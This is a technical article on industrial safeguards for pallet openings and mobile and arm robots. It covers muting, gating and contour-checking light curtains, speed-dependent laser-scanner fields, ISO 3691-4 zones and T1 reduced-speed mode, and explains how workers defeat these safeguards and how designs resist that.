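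Dei Svaldi and Charpentier used the same database to study 457 accidents with automated equipment. Of the accidents where a safeguard existed but did not protect the victim, 21% happened because someone had disabled it and another 8% because someone had temporarily neutralised it. In about 35%, the safeguard was unsuitable, badly installed or misused. This breakdown does not list muting separately either.

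### How often people defeat safeguards

Surveys give a better idea of how common defeat is, though they rely on estimates. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on 17.2%.

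Only 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat protective devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. DGUV says this is because people generally find protective devices less of a hindrance. But the survey had no question about muting, and respondents could easily overlook a taped muting sensor because the light curtain still appears to work.

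*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) surveyed about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the experts estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had defeated safeguards. The later figure is lower, at 27.2%, and 57.3% of the later respondents thought defeat had become rarer, but the two surveys do not show a decline in the wood and metal sector. The 2024 report describes the older result as applying to metalworking machines, and its own estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6%.

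Respondents most often cited troubleshooting as the occasion for defeating protection (63.3%), followed by set-up and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). This matters for muting because a misaligned sensor or a flickering signal stops the line, and each false stop gives staff a reason to tape over a sensor. Staff may therefore disable a design that is hard to trigger falsely but often stops for legitimate loads.

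Just over half the respondents (50.7%) said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Among respondents at companies that tolerated defeating safeguards, 36.8% reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% at other companies. Company size may explain part of the difference. DREETS Normandie (2026), a French labour inspectorate, describes a death at a machine whose safety interlocks someone had disabled in the electrical cabinet, with the employer's knowledge.

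EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to tampering and cites the same German survey. But the survey's 16 questions don't cover the number of injuries, so the figure must come from somewhere else.

### Empty pallets and taped sensors

Photoelectric muting sensors have difficulty detecting mesh containers because the beam passes through the mesh. Some builders aim the sensors at the pallet underneath instead. IPESearch's *Improving machine safety* (2026), an article that promotes solutions from the sensor maker Leuze, says this is not permitted because anyone could disable the curtain by placing an empty pallet in the opening.

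Leuze's alternative, Smart Process Gating, has no separate muting sensors. Shortly before a load arrives, the conveyor's controller sends the light curtain a signal. If something interrupts the beams within the next four seconds, the curtain counts the interruption as the second signal and keeps its outputs on. Gating ends when the curtain is clear again or when the controller withdraws its signal. SICK sells a similar system, Safe Entry Exit, which adds time and sequence checks and which the company says is certified by the testing body TÜV.

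There is no muting sensor to tape over, and pushing an empty pallet into the opening stops the machine unless the controller has signalled that a load is coming. Martin Kidman, a safety specialist at SICK, mentions bar codes and radio tags as other ways to identify material in ordinary muting. These can confirm that the right load has arrived, but not whether a person has entered with it.

Gating depends heavily on the controller's timing. IPESearch specifies that the load must be less than 200 mm from the curtain when the signal arrives, so that nobody can slip in ahead of the load. On the palletiser's conveyor, which moves at 0.2 m/s, the signal must come in the last second before the load reaches the curtain. But the curtain would also accept a signal that came four seconds early, when the load is 800 mm away and there is enough room for a person in front of it. The builder has to check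 that the controller's program sends the signal only within the last second.

A false signal from the controller is also more serious here than in the four-sensor layout. There, even with a false muting enable signal, two pairs of sensors must still detect a load in the right order. With gating, the controller supplies one of the two signals, and a person can supply the other by walking into the curtain within four seconds. The time limit should at least prevent a permanently stuck signal from leaving the opening unprotected.

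With either system, the curtain is still off while the load passes. In a 2022 guide, SICK lists this brief suspension as a residual risk of classic muting and says that Safe Entry Exit also suspends protection briefly. If the controller signals that an empty pallet is coming, the curtain turns off just as it would for a full one. DGUV's *Ein- und Auslauföffnungen für Paletten* (2012), an article on pallet openings, calls for a different system where low loads or empty pallets are common. That system detects the height of the load and turns off only that much of the curtain.

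### Walking beside a load or riding on it

The simplest way to stop people walking in beside a load is to keep the gap narrow. BGN's *Zugang zu den Schutzbereichen von Palettierern* (2014), a checklist from the German accident insurer for the food industry, allows at most 230 mm between the load and the light barrier. DGUV gives the same figure and notes that it is easy to check because it is about a man's hand span. IPESearch gives the limit as 200 mm and reports that real gaps are often much larger, especially beside partly loaded pallets.

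Where people work near the opening and the load is heavy, DGUV instead recommends leaving at least 500 mm on each side of the load, enough to avoid crushing a whole body, and closing the gaps with interlocked swing doors. Pushing a door open stops the machine. Sloping metal plates can also make it harder to stand beside the load, but DGUV does not accept them as a substitute for access protection.

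Swing doors can also cover the path of the load itself. In one design from INRS, the exit cycle releases a bolt, the pallet pushes the doors open and springs close them behind it. The next cycle can start only when the bolt is back in place and switches have confirmed the position of each door's lock. In another version, opening the doors normally stops the machine, but the control system suspends this interlock while a pallet leaves. That version still uses muting, but on a door instead of a light curtain, so the signals from the exit cycle and a pallet sensor must be as reliable as those used to mute a light curtain.

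A safety laser scanner mounted upright can protect, without doors, the space around a load. The scanner sweeps its beam across the opening and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. When a load arrives, the control system selects a protective field with a gap in the shape of the load, and the rest of the opening stays protected. The field can cover the space beside a narrow pallet and above a low load, where somebody might be riding.

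Leuze's version has two scanners that together form a closed vertical field. Distance sensors on both sides of the conveyor, or the scanners themselves, measure the position and width of the goods, and the safety system opens only the corresponding part of the field. In SICK's Safe Portal, the scanner evaluates several fields at once. Some detect the material, and the system adjusts the protective fields to match.

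In an example from INRS, a person faints and falls onto the conveyor, the scanner measures an outline unlike that of the usual packages, and the machine stops. A single scanner cannot monitor the area in the load's shadow, so INRS suggests placing two in the upper corners of the opening. It also warns that these systems can be difficult to set up.

The system can mismeasure the load. If a person walks close beside a narrow pallet, the distance sensors might register the two as one wider load, and the system would then open the field for both. IPESearch says Leuze's system reliably detects people walking or riding alongside, but does not explain how it rules out this error. Limiting the system to a few expected widths and requiring the width to stay constant during the passage would help.

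Scanners also limit the safety function to PL d, the level Leuze claims for its system. A Type 4 curtain does not have this limit, but ordinary muting would leave the space beside the load unprotected while it passes through.

### Loads that stop in the opening and curtains that stay off

BGN's checklist prohibits a load from stopping or waiting in the muted opening, because someone could get in through the gap beside it. SICK's belt-stop function allows such waits, but it might not detect a person who squeezed in beside the load, since the load is blocking the same beams. The gap therefore has to be narrow enough to keep people out while the conveyor is stopped.

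The ice cream factory planned to install a second curtain so that one of the two would always be active. INRS describes this arrangement for a machine that takes in pallets. Normally the inner curtain is active, and a forklift can put down a pallet between the two. When the cycle starts, a safety relay activates the outer curtain and switches off the inner one, and the conveyor carries the pallet into the machine.

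The space between the curtains has to be long enough for a load, at least 1.2 m for the palletiser, so a person could also stand there undetected. Someone standing beside the pallet when the relay switched over would already be past the outer curtain and could walk into the machine without breaking an active beam. INRS therefore specifies that the pallet's position must leave no room for a person beside it.

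On a fast line that produces long runs of the same load, the pallets can block the exit in place of a second curtain. A pallet may leave only when the next one has arrived behind it, so there is always at least one in the way. The protection is weaker when production restarts, and the last pallet of a batch has none behind it. INRS requires a supervisor to approve the restart and to release the last pallet.

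Forklifts create a similar problem because they leave the opening clear after driving in. In some installations, two induction loops in the floor or two ultrasonic sensors detect the forklift and mute the curtain. IPESearch reports that a new draft of EN 415-4, the standard for palletisers, no longer permits this. A person on foot might assume that the forklift has stopped the machine by breaking the curtain, and follow the forklift in while the machine is still running.

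In Leuze's alternative, the truck stops the machine. When it drives out, the loops detect a particular sequence and the machine restarts automatically. Leuze claims PL d for this as well and offers radar for floors where loops are impractical. The curtain always stays on, but the context signal controls the restart, so a false sequence could start the machine with someone still inside. Production also stops during every truck visit.

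### One opening between two hazard zones

Palletisers often feed a wrapping machine that has its own fence. A builder may place a single muted curtain where the conveyor passes between the two fenced areas. The 2026 edition of IEC 62046 has a drawing, labelled "incorrect application", of a production line with two conveyors and two hazard zones, followed by a corrected version.

BGN's checklist requires a curtain between two protected areas to act on both, because otherwise a person can reach the palletiser through the wrapper's area without stopping the palletiser. For example, a technician who opens the wrapper's gate to change the film stops the wrapper but not the palletiser. If the curtain between them acts only on the wrapper, the technician can then walk through it to the running palletiser.

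Connecting the curtain to both machines solves this only while the curtain is active. The outer muting sensors, B1 and B2, are now inside the wrapper's fence, where the technician can reach them. A load stopped in the opening might also have left the curtain muted. The builder could block the muting enable signal while the wrapper gate is open, since no load should be moving through then. A scanner field around the load would also keep the rest of the opening protected.

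### Curtains that recognise a load by its outline

Some light curtains stay active during the passage and stop the machine unless the pattern of blocked beams matches a permitted load. INRS describes a simple version with three offset beams, a, b and c. A pallet moving in the right direction blocks a, then a and b, then all three, then b and c, then only c. Any other combination stops the machine. A person who cannot block all three beams at once would at some point block b alone, which would stop the machine. For machines that take pallets in, INRS tells the builder to check that a pedestrian cannot block all three beams at once.

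SICK's C4000 Fusion applies more detailed rules to many beams. The builder specifies how many objects may be in the field, how wide and how far apart they may be, and in what direction and order they must move. According to Kidman, these rules can describe the feet of a pallet, the wheels of a trolley or a mesh crate. In SICK's example, the C4000 Fusion distinguishes a person from the skid that carries a car body along a production line.

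Suppose the palletiser's loads stand on pallets with three feet, each 15 cm long, spaced 37.5 cm apart. The curtain lies flat just above the rollers, and its beams cross the conveyor every 2 cm along its length. The electronics repeatedly check which beams are blocked, group neighbouring blocked beams into objects, and compare those objects with the permitted values. The settings below are invented to illustrate the method.

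| Check | Permitted | Pallet leaving | Person walking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Length of each object | 13 to 17 cm | 14 to 16 cm | 10 to 12 cm (a shin) |
| Gap between objects | 35 to 40 cm | 36 to 38 cm | changes with each step |
| Direction | outwards | outwards | inwards |

Failing any one check stops the machine. The person has a permitted number of legs but fails the other three checks. In thick boots, a leg might be the right length, but the gap between the legs would still change as the person walked. INRS lists much the same criteria for horizontal curtains: the width of the foot or leg, the length of the stride and the order in which the beams are blocked.

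These rules would also stop the worker with the trolley in the muting example. Even if the rules allowed trolleys in, the worker's legs would appear behind the wheels as extra objects at changing distances.

Checking an outline can take longer than detecting a single broken beam. A pallet foot that has only partly entered the field looks shorter than it is, so its length can't be checked until a beam behind it is clear. A shin would be about 11 cm into the field before it failed the length check, and the builder would have to include that distance in the separation distance.

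Smart Box Detection, a function of SICK's deTec4 curtain, applies a simpler rule to cartons and similar goods. SICK lists it separately from muting in the curtain's manual. The curtain stands upright, and the load must look rectangular from the side, as a carton or an upright drum does. A box 40 cm high blocks the same beams from its front edge to its rear edge, whereas a person's outline changes as a foot, a knee and then the trunk pass through. The beams above the box stay active, so a hand reaching over it stops the machine. SICK says the function can save space by replacing the tunnel guards that keep people's arms away from the hazard.

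### What the certificate covers and how the rules can fail

According to Kidman, the C4000 Fusion is rated PL e and SIL 3. This is a manufacturer's claim and covers only the device. The builder still has to validate the pattern they enter by testing it with the real loads and with people trying to get past it.

SICK does use the language of learning for these products. *Light curtain becomes more discriminating* (2005), a notice in the journal *Sensor Review*, reports that the C4000 automatically learns the profiles of objects passing through it. SICK's manual for the C4000 family lists a "teach-in of individual objects", and its *C40E-1202FY010* (2025), a data sheet for one model, lists "self-teaching" functions for goods and pallets. The teaching appears to record an object's dimensions for later comparison. It does not require examples of people and loads, as a trained recogniser would.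 A curtain can therefore distinguish people from material, with a claimed rating of PL e, by comparing a few measured lengths with fixed limits.

Those measurements cover only what crosses the plane of the beams. A horizontal curtain at the level of the pallet's feet cannot detect a person sitting on the load, because the feet still have the right lengths and gaps. An upright curtain would detect a rider who rises above a box, but not a person crouching beside a tall one, because the box already blocks the beams that the person would block. An arm reaching in beside a box and below its top edge could also go undetected. The gap at the side must therefore still be narrow, or the builder must add a second sensor in another plane.

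The permitted ranges can also be too wide. Loose wrapping or a splintered pallet foot changes the outline and stops the machine, which tempts staff to relax the settings. If someone lowered the minimum length in the example from 13 cm to 10 cm to accept damaged feet, every shin would pass that check. Only the gap and direction checks would remain, and a person walking out with one leg in the field at a time could pass both.

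## Protective fields that change with a mobile robot's speed

A mobile robot that collects full pallets from the palletiser drives through aisles where people walk, so no fence or fixed curtain can separate the two. Instead, the robot carries safety laser scanners that monitor a protective field close to the floor.

Earlier vehicles relied on bump strips, which are contact sensors. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) explains that a vehicle with a bump strip has to move slowly enough to stop without injuring the person it has touched. SICK released its first Category 3 safety laser scanner in 1994. Laser scanners detect people well ahead of the vehicle, which made much higher speeds possible.

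A mobile robot needs a longer protective field at full speed than at low speed, because it needs more room to brake. If it kept the long field when it slowed down to manoeuvre in tight spaces, the field would reach shelves, walls and other robots, and each of them would stop it. Field switching therefore selects a longer or shorter field as the robot's speed changes.

### How the robot selects a field

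The MiR1200 Pallet Jack, from the Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), has three scanners that together cover its whole surroundings, according to MiR (2025). The manual page *Field switching and Personnel detection* describes the two safety functions that use them. Field switching selects one of several predefined fields based on the robot's speed, which encoders on the motors measure. Personnel detection stops the robot when the scanners detect something wider than about 70 mm in that field. The robot starts moving again automatically once the field has been clear for two seconds.

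The protective fields grow with the robot's speed, bend in the direction it is turning, and are larger when it carries a load. They fit only the loads they were configured for, and MiR's *Pallet and payload specifications* warns that a pallet with different dimensions makes them inadequate.

An encoder emits pulses as a wheel or motor turns. At 50 pulses per centimetre of travel, 5,000 pulses per second correspond to 1 m/s. SICK's *microScan3 Pro I/O, microScan3 Pro I/O − EFI‑pro* (2023), the manual for a scanner that can be used on such vehicles, requires each encoder to have two outputs whose pulses are a quarter of a cycle apart. The order of the pulses shows whether the vehicle is moving forwards or backwards.

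The builder draws every field in advance and links it to a set of input conditions, such as "forwards, between 0.3 and 1 m/s". During operation the scanner selects the field that matches the current conditions rather than computing a new one, so the builder can test every field before the robot enters service. Pilz's *Safe automation of automated guided vehicle systems* describes a scanner with up to 70 fields.

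The encoders may connect directly to the scanner, or a safety controller may evaluate their signals and send the scanner a code that selects the field. On the microScan3, each control input has two wires that must always carry opposite signals. Two inputs therefore have four wires, and only four of the 16 possible signal combinations are valid. If an invalid combination lasts longer than a short set delay, the scanner switches off all its safety outputs and the robot stops. A broken wire therefore stops the robot once that wire should be carrying a signal.

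A short circuit can still turn one valid code into another. SICK recommends laying the cables where nothing can damage them or, failing that, having the scanner monitor the order of the codes. The builder can allow one or two codes to follow each code. Because a robot cannot get from standstill to 2 m/s without passing through the speeds in between, a jump from the code for the shortest field to the code for the longest must be an error, and the scanner switches off.

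Turning makes it harder to select the right field. Suppose a robot steers by driving two wheels, 0.5 m apart, at different speeds. With the left wheel at 1 m/s and the right at 0.5 m/s, its centre follows a circle of 0.75 m radius. If it needs 0.5 m to stop and stays on that circle, it ends up 16 cm to the right of its original line of travel and turned by almost 40°. A straight field would miss part of that path.

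The microScan3 lets the builder set how far the two encoder speeds may differ, but above 0.1 m/s it tolerates opposite directions of rotation for at most 0.4 s. A robot that turns on the spot drives its wheels in opposite directions for longer than that, so its builder can't simply connect one encoder on each wheel to this scanner. In Pilz's arrangement, a safety controller compares the two axes' encoder values to derive the direction of movement.

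### How long each field must be

The robot keeps moving at full speed while the scanner and the controller react, and then it brakes. Its stopping distance is

s = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The table uses illustrative values, a reaction time of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², which do not describe any particular robot.

| Speed | Travel while reacting | Travel while braking | Stopping distance | Field length with 0.25 m of supplements |
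|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.09 m | 0.05 m | 0.14 m | 0.39 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | 0.80 m | 1.05 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.60 m | 2.85 m |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 m/s more than triples the stopping distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

The last column adds two of SICK's supplements, 100 mm for measurement error and 150 mm for feet. The first is SICK's figure for the scanner model with the longest range, and the second applies to vehicles with less than 120 mm of ground clearance. DGUV stresses that users must apply the manufacturer's supplement for measurement error, because without it the field does not allow for the combined effects of reflectivity, distance, temperature and ageing. A retroreflector within 6 m of the field requires another 350 mm. The builder must also allow for brakes that weaken with age, and one of SICK's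 examples adds 10% to the stopping distance for this.

Each field covers a range of speeds, so the builder has to size it for the fastest speed in that range. At 0.4 m/s the robot needs only 0.45 m including supplements, but if the range runs from 0.3 to 1 m/s, the active field is 1.05 m long. Narrower ranges would keep the field closer to the length the robot needs, but the builder would have to draw and test more fields.

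The scanner's range also limits the speed. SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), the manual for an outdoor model, requires the builder to reduce the speed if the calculated field is longer than the scanner can monitor. The microScan3 comes in versions with maximum protective fields of 4, 5.5 and 9 m. With the values in the table, the 4 m version would limit the robot to about 2.4 m/s and the 9 m version to about 3.9 m/s.

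A wrong selection has severe consequences. Suppose the 1 m/s field is active while the robot is moving at 2 m/s, and ignore the supplements. The scanner detects a person 0.8 m ahead. The robot covers 0.6 m before the brakes act, which leaves 0.2 m for braking:

v = √(2² − 2 × 1 × 0.2) = √3.6 ≈ 1.9 m/s

The robot hits the person at 1.9 m/s, with 90% of its kinetic energy. Even if all 0.25 m of supplements were available for braking, the impact speed would be about 1.8 m/s. If the 0.3 m/s field were active at 1 m/s, the robot would cover the 0.14 m before it began to brake.

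### Changing speed and field in the right order

The longer field has to become active before the robot speeds up, and the shorter field may become active only after the robot has slowed down.

Suppose a person is standing 1.5 m in front of a robot that is moving at 1 m/s and about to accelerate to 2 m/s. If the 2.6 m field becomes active first, the scanner detects the person at once, and the robot stops after 0.8 m, 0.7 m short of the person. If the robot instead accelerates at 1 m/s² with the 0.8 m field still active, it is already moving at 1.55 m/s when the person enters the field, and it hits them at about 1.3 m/s.

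Where encoders trigger the switch, the field follows the speed, so the threshold has to be below the speed for which the builder sized the shorter field. The gap between the two depends on the switching delay. SICK's manual gives a calculation for this. By default, the microScan3 must detect an object in two successive scans before it switches off. After a change of field it needs only one, and the time this saves is available for the change itself:

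available time = (2 − 1) × scan time

A scanner with a scan time of 50 ms has 50 ms to change fields without delaying detection. If a controller with electronic outputs selects the field, SICK allows 12 ms for the controller's signals to settle and 12 ms for the scanner to process them, so the change takes 24 ms and fits within the limit. Relays can take 150 ms to settle, which brings the total to 162 ms, and the change must then start 112 ms earlier. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 22 cm in those 112 ms. The builder also has to include any delay before the signal reaches the scanner, such as the controller's processing time.

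If the builder cannot determine the right moment to switch fields because processing times vary, SICK recommends letting the old and new fields overlap or monitoring both for a while. This can cause an unnecessary stop, but the shorter field is never the only one active at the higher speed.

Robots usually slow down for people before they have to stop. A warning field, which extends beyond the protective field, can signal the ordinary controller to reduce speed. SICK prohibits using warning fields for safety because the scanner's safety rating does not cover them. Protection does not depend on the warning field here, because if the controller fails to slow the robot, the encoders still measure the higher speed, the longer protective field stays active, and the robot stops when the person enters it. Ordinary software can therefore request a lower speed, but the protective field shortens only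 after the wheels have slowed.

### When the speed signal is wrong

SICK requires the parts that select the protective field to meet the same safety level as the safety function itself, because a field that is too short can disable protection just as a stuck contactor can. In many cases the required level is PL d.

MiR's *Safety functions overview*, from the manual of the smaller MiR250, rates both functions at PL d, with a PFH of 4.01 × 10⁻⁷ for field switching and 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ for personnel detection. In a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night, these values correspond to about 3.5 and 6.4 dangerous failures a year. Protecting a person in front of a fast robot requires both functions, and their PFH values add up to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the limit for PL d. But the two functions probably share the scanners and the safety controller, in which case the sum counts those parts twice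 and is too high.

To switch fields by speed, SICK requires two independent encoders with separate cables. When their readings differ, the scanner uses the higher speed, which selects the longer field. If one encoder fails and reads zero while the robot is moving at 1 m/s, the other keeps the right field active. Above 0.3 m/s, the scanner allows an excessive difference for up to 20 s and then stops the robot.

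If both encoders fail at once, the scanner receives no pulses and selects the field for standstill, although the robot may be moving. SICK warns about this and tells the builder to exclude any common cause of failure. For instance, two encoders on the same shaft would both stop if the coupling that drove them broke.

Comparing the encoders also fails to reveal a setting that is wrong for both. The builder has to enter how many pulses each encoder emits per centimetre travelled. If the true number is 50 and someone enters 60 for both, the scanner calculates 1 m/s when the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s. The robot then needs 1.08 m to stop, but the field allows for only 0.8 m. Only a test on the real vehicle would find such a systematic fault.

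SICK's configuration software includes a verification step. The software reads the settings back from the scanner and compares them with the project on the computer, and the user then confirms a report. The comparison proves that the scanner received the intended file, but the person reading the report must still judge whether 60 was the right number.

The microScan3 can also use speed to check a field selection made by a controller. The controller selects the field through the control inputs, and the scanner switches off its outputs if the measured speed is outside the range for that field. If the controller wrongly selected the 1 m/s field at 2 m/s, the robot would therefore stop instead of continuing with a shorter field. However, in this mode the scanner allows the encoders to differ by more than the configured tolerance for 60 s.

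### What ISO 3691-4 requires

ISO 3691-4, first published in 2020, is the type-C standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, a brochure from a German testing company, counts 27 safety functions in the 2020 edition, each with a minimum PL. Personnel detection and brake control both need PL d, while parking brake control needs only PL b.

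The older European standard, EN 1525, required a detector to generate a signal that the brakes could use to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland points out that this requires assessing the whole chain, including the brakes.

The standard also regulates the places where the truck drives. It divides them into operating zones, operating hazard zones, restricted zones and confined zones, and it links the permitted speed to the zone, the free space around the truck and whether personnel detection is active. TÜV Rheinland reproduces the 2020 rules for a truck with more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and in front:

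| | Detection active | Detection muted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | rated speed | 0.3 m/s |
| Type of zone | operating zone | operating hazard zone |
| Floor marking or extra warnings | not required | required |

A robot may have to mute detection to dock, because it must drive closer to a rack or conveyor than any protective field would allow. The standard allows this if the robot moves slowly and warns people nearby. At 0.3 m/s a robot has 9% of the kinetic energy it has at 1 m/s, and it takes 1.7 s to cross half a metre, which gives an attentive person time to step aside. But nothing on board stops the robot for someone who does not notice it or has nowhere to go.

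When the MiR250's protective fields are muted, a separate safety function rated PL d cuts the power and applies spring-loaded brakes if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s. Someone then has to press the restart button, whereas the robot restarts by itself after an ordinary stop for a person.

The monitor checks the robot's speed but not its location. If a robot muted its fields in the wrong place, it would still be limited to 0.3 m/s, but no floor marking would warn people there. Safety therefore also depends on the signal that identifies the dock. For position-dependent switching, SICK requires two independently wired sources, such as two position switches.

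The second edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), updated Annex A, which contains the zone requirements, so a builder cannot simply rely on the 2020 clearances. The exchange itself still appears to apply. MiR based the MiR1200's design on the 2023 edition, and in *General safety precautions* it still tells users to mark docking areas as operating hazard zones, for example with tape. The MiR250's manual keeps the 0.3 m/s limit.

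The new edition also introduced the term "active detection field". According to Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), the edition sets detailed requirements for this field and specifies when trucks may drive faster in restricted zones, which requires a detailed hazard analysis and additional measures.

Because Annex A is a mandatory part of the standard, conformity depends partly on the site. The scanner maker can certify the scanner, and the robot maker can declare the PL of field switching, but neither can guarantee that the floor tape stays in place. Protective field sizes can also change during a product's life. The June 2023 revisions to the MiR250's user guide include updated sizes (MiR, 2023).

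### People and objects that the field does not cover

The stopping-distance formula includes the robot's speed but not the person's. It assumes that the person recognises the danger and stands still, as SICK's outdoor scanner manual states. For a fixed light curtain, by contrast, the person's walking speed determines most of the separation distance.

With the values used above, a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 1.3 s to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time, so the field would have to be 2.9 m long instead of 0.8 m. With the shorter field, the two would meet just as the robot began to brake. A robot with fields long enough for walking people would need so much free space that it could hardly move in a busy aisle, which may explain why designers accept the assumption.

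People who step in from the side have even less protection. If someone comes out from behind a rack 40 cm in front of the same robot, the robot covers 30 cm before braking and hits the person at about 0.9 m/s, even though every component works correctly. TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. A site can reduce this risk by lowering speeds at blind corners or putting barriers at the ends of racks.

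Protective fields can also leave feet exposed, because the scanner normally detects a leg above the foot and the toes may be closer to the robot than the point it measures. SICK's supplement of up to 150 mm is meant to cover this difference. MiR warns that the MiR1200's fields do not account for feet and that the robot may drive over people's feet. Its remedy is to inform staff about the fields and have them wear safety shoes, so foot protection depends on the staff themselves.

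The scanner also monitors only one plane. SICK limits the plane's height to 200 mm so that the scanner reliably detects people lying on the floor, and recommends 150 mm in many cases. A table top or the raised forks of another truck would be above that plane. MiR prohibits ladders and scaffolds in the robot's working area because the robot may drive into one with a person on it. Ladder legs can easily be narrower than the 70 mm that personnel detection requires.

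Finally, the braking distance depends on the floor. The MiR250 stops within its field only if the load, its centre of mass and the friction of the floor are within the specified limits. For the MiR1200, MiR specifies a clean, dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.60 to 0.80 and no slope at the rated load. On a patch of oil with a coefficient of 0.05, no vehicle could brake at more than about 0.5 m/s². The example robot, moving at 1 m/s with a field of 0.8 m, would then hit a person at 0.7 m/s. Its encoders measure only how fast the wheels turn, so they could not detect the oil before the robot braked.

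### Zone selection in IEC 62046 and the difference from muting

The second edition of the product standard for laser scanners (IEC, 2008) already clarified how a device must handle the selection of multiple detection zones. The 2026 edition of IEC 62046 has a separate clause on automatic zone selection, 6.2.7, which takes up about one page, compared with about four for muting. A short informative annex adds a general example to the two examples with materials mentioned earlier.

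The new clause does not automatically apply to mobile robots. The 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4 cites the 2018 edition of IEC 62046, and under ISO's rules only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. A robot maker can follow the 2026 edition voluntarily, but ISO would have to amend ISO 3691-4 to make that edition binding for conformity.

It makes sense to treat the two functions separately because the scanner, unlike a muted curtain, keeps detecting people at every speed. A shorter field is acceptable only because the slower robot needs less room to stop. A field of 0.39 m at 0.3 m/s gives a stationary person the same protection as one of 2.85 m at 2 m/s.

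The triggers also differ. A person with a trolley can set off muting sensors as a pallet would, but encoders measure the robot's own motion, which determines how long the field must be. A passer-by therefore cannot make a fast robot appear slow. Someone would have to tamper with both encoders or change the configuration to defeat the selection.

This advantage disappears when location triggers the change. In warehouses with narrow aisles, a German standard, DIN 15185-2, requires an industrial truck's protective field to activate automatically when the truck enters an aisle and to stay active until it leaves. Here the context signal adds protection, so the dangerous fault is a missing signal rather than a false one, because a truck that fails to detect the aisle drives in without the field. A broken cable can cause the same failure if the builder wires the signal so that its absence means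 "no aisle".

Field selection on the microScan3 can also be used for muting. For any set of input conditions, the builder can replace the field with a setting that keeps the safety output permanently on. SICK warns that this has the same effect as a field that is always clear. Selecting this setting suspends the robot's protection, and a low speed alone does not restore it. If the builder leaves an entry in the table empty, the software assigns the opposite setting, which keeps the output off and the robot at a standstill.

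## Reduced-speed modes and distance-dependent speed on robot arms

Unlike a mobile robot, which carries its protective field with it, a robot arm usually works behind a fence with an interlocked gate. Suppose the palletiser stacks its boxes with such an arm. Opening the gate stops the arm, but a technician has to stand next to it and move it a few millimetres at a time to set the exact spot where the gripper picks up a box. In its guide to industrial robots, DGUV accepts that some of this work has to happen inside the fence.

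The technician therefore selects a manual reduced-speed mode, often labelled T1, in which the gate may stay open. The technician then relies on a lockable mode selector, a speed limit of at most 250 mm/s, a switch that stops the arm on release, and sole control of the robot instead of the fence. These conditions come from ISO 10218, the type-C standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the safeguards.

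### The selector and control from one place

According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 calls for a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch whose key can be removed in every position. Each position may allow only one mode. A technician who takes the key can be sure that nobody outside will switch the robot back to automatic.

An access code may replace the key, but a colleague who knows the code can enter it. DGUV accepts codes only if they are as safe as a key, and tells builders to consider how people might misuse the selector to bypass a safeguard. In the German laser-welding accident mentioned earlier, somebody had switched off a light curtain by selecting set-up mode.

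The robot must also ignore commands from elsewhere. ManualsLib's *Work inside the manipulator's working range*, a page from an older robot manual, states that manual mode blocks operation from a computer link or a remote control panel. Otherwise, the production system could start the next cycle while the technician's head is beside the gripper. Part 1 of the new edition (ISO, 2025) lists this "single-point-of-control" among the robot's safety functions.

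### The enabling switch

The technician moves the arm with a teach pendant, a handheld control unit with a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, and a startled person may do either. When a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes through the middle position again, and this must not re-enable the arm. DGUV notes that older robots may still have two-position switches, which stop the arm only on release, but robots built since February 2007 must have three-position switches.

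Pressing the enabling switch alone must not start a movement. The technician also has to hold down a movement key, known as a hold-to-run control. DGUV warns that the signal from this key does not have to be fail-safe. If the key has failed in the "pressed" state, the arm starts as soon as the technician squeezes the enabling switch. DGUV wants employers to mention this in training.

A three-position switch is hard to tape down because the tape has to hold it exactly in the middle. ABB adds a check on one of its older robots. If the motors switch off for any reason while someone is pressing the switch, that person must release it before the motors can come on again. A taped switch therefore keeps the motors from restarting, although the tape could go unnoticed until someone tries to restart them.

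Each enabling switch protects one person. DGUV assumes that only the programmer is in the danger zone and asks for additional measures, such as a second enabling switch, for anyone else who has to be there. It also asks manufacturers to provide a connection for extra switches from the start.

The pendant also has an emergency-stop button, so unplugging the pendant to use it on another robot opens the emergency-stop circuit and stops the whole line. Builders therefore bypass that part of the circuit for a few minutes. DGUV notes that the standards do not specify how to do this, and recommends a time limit in case the bypass button sticks or someone wedges it in. An ordinary relay may do the timing.

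### What a limit of 250 mm/s achieves

According to an early edition of ISO 10218, which ABB quotes in the same manual, reduced speed is meant to give people enough time to get away or stop the robot. If the technician takes half a second to let go of the switch and the arm then brakes at 3.75 m/s², it would move another 13 cm at an initial speed of 250 mm/s, compared with 105 cm at 1.5 m/s, a plausible production speed.

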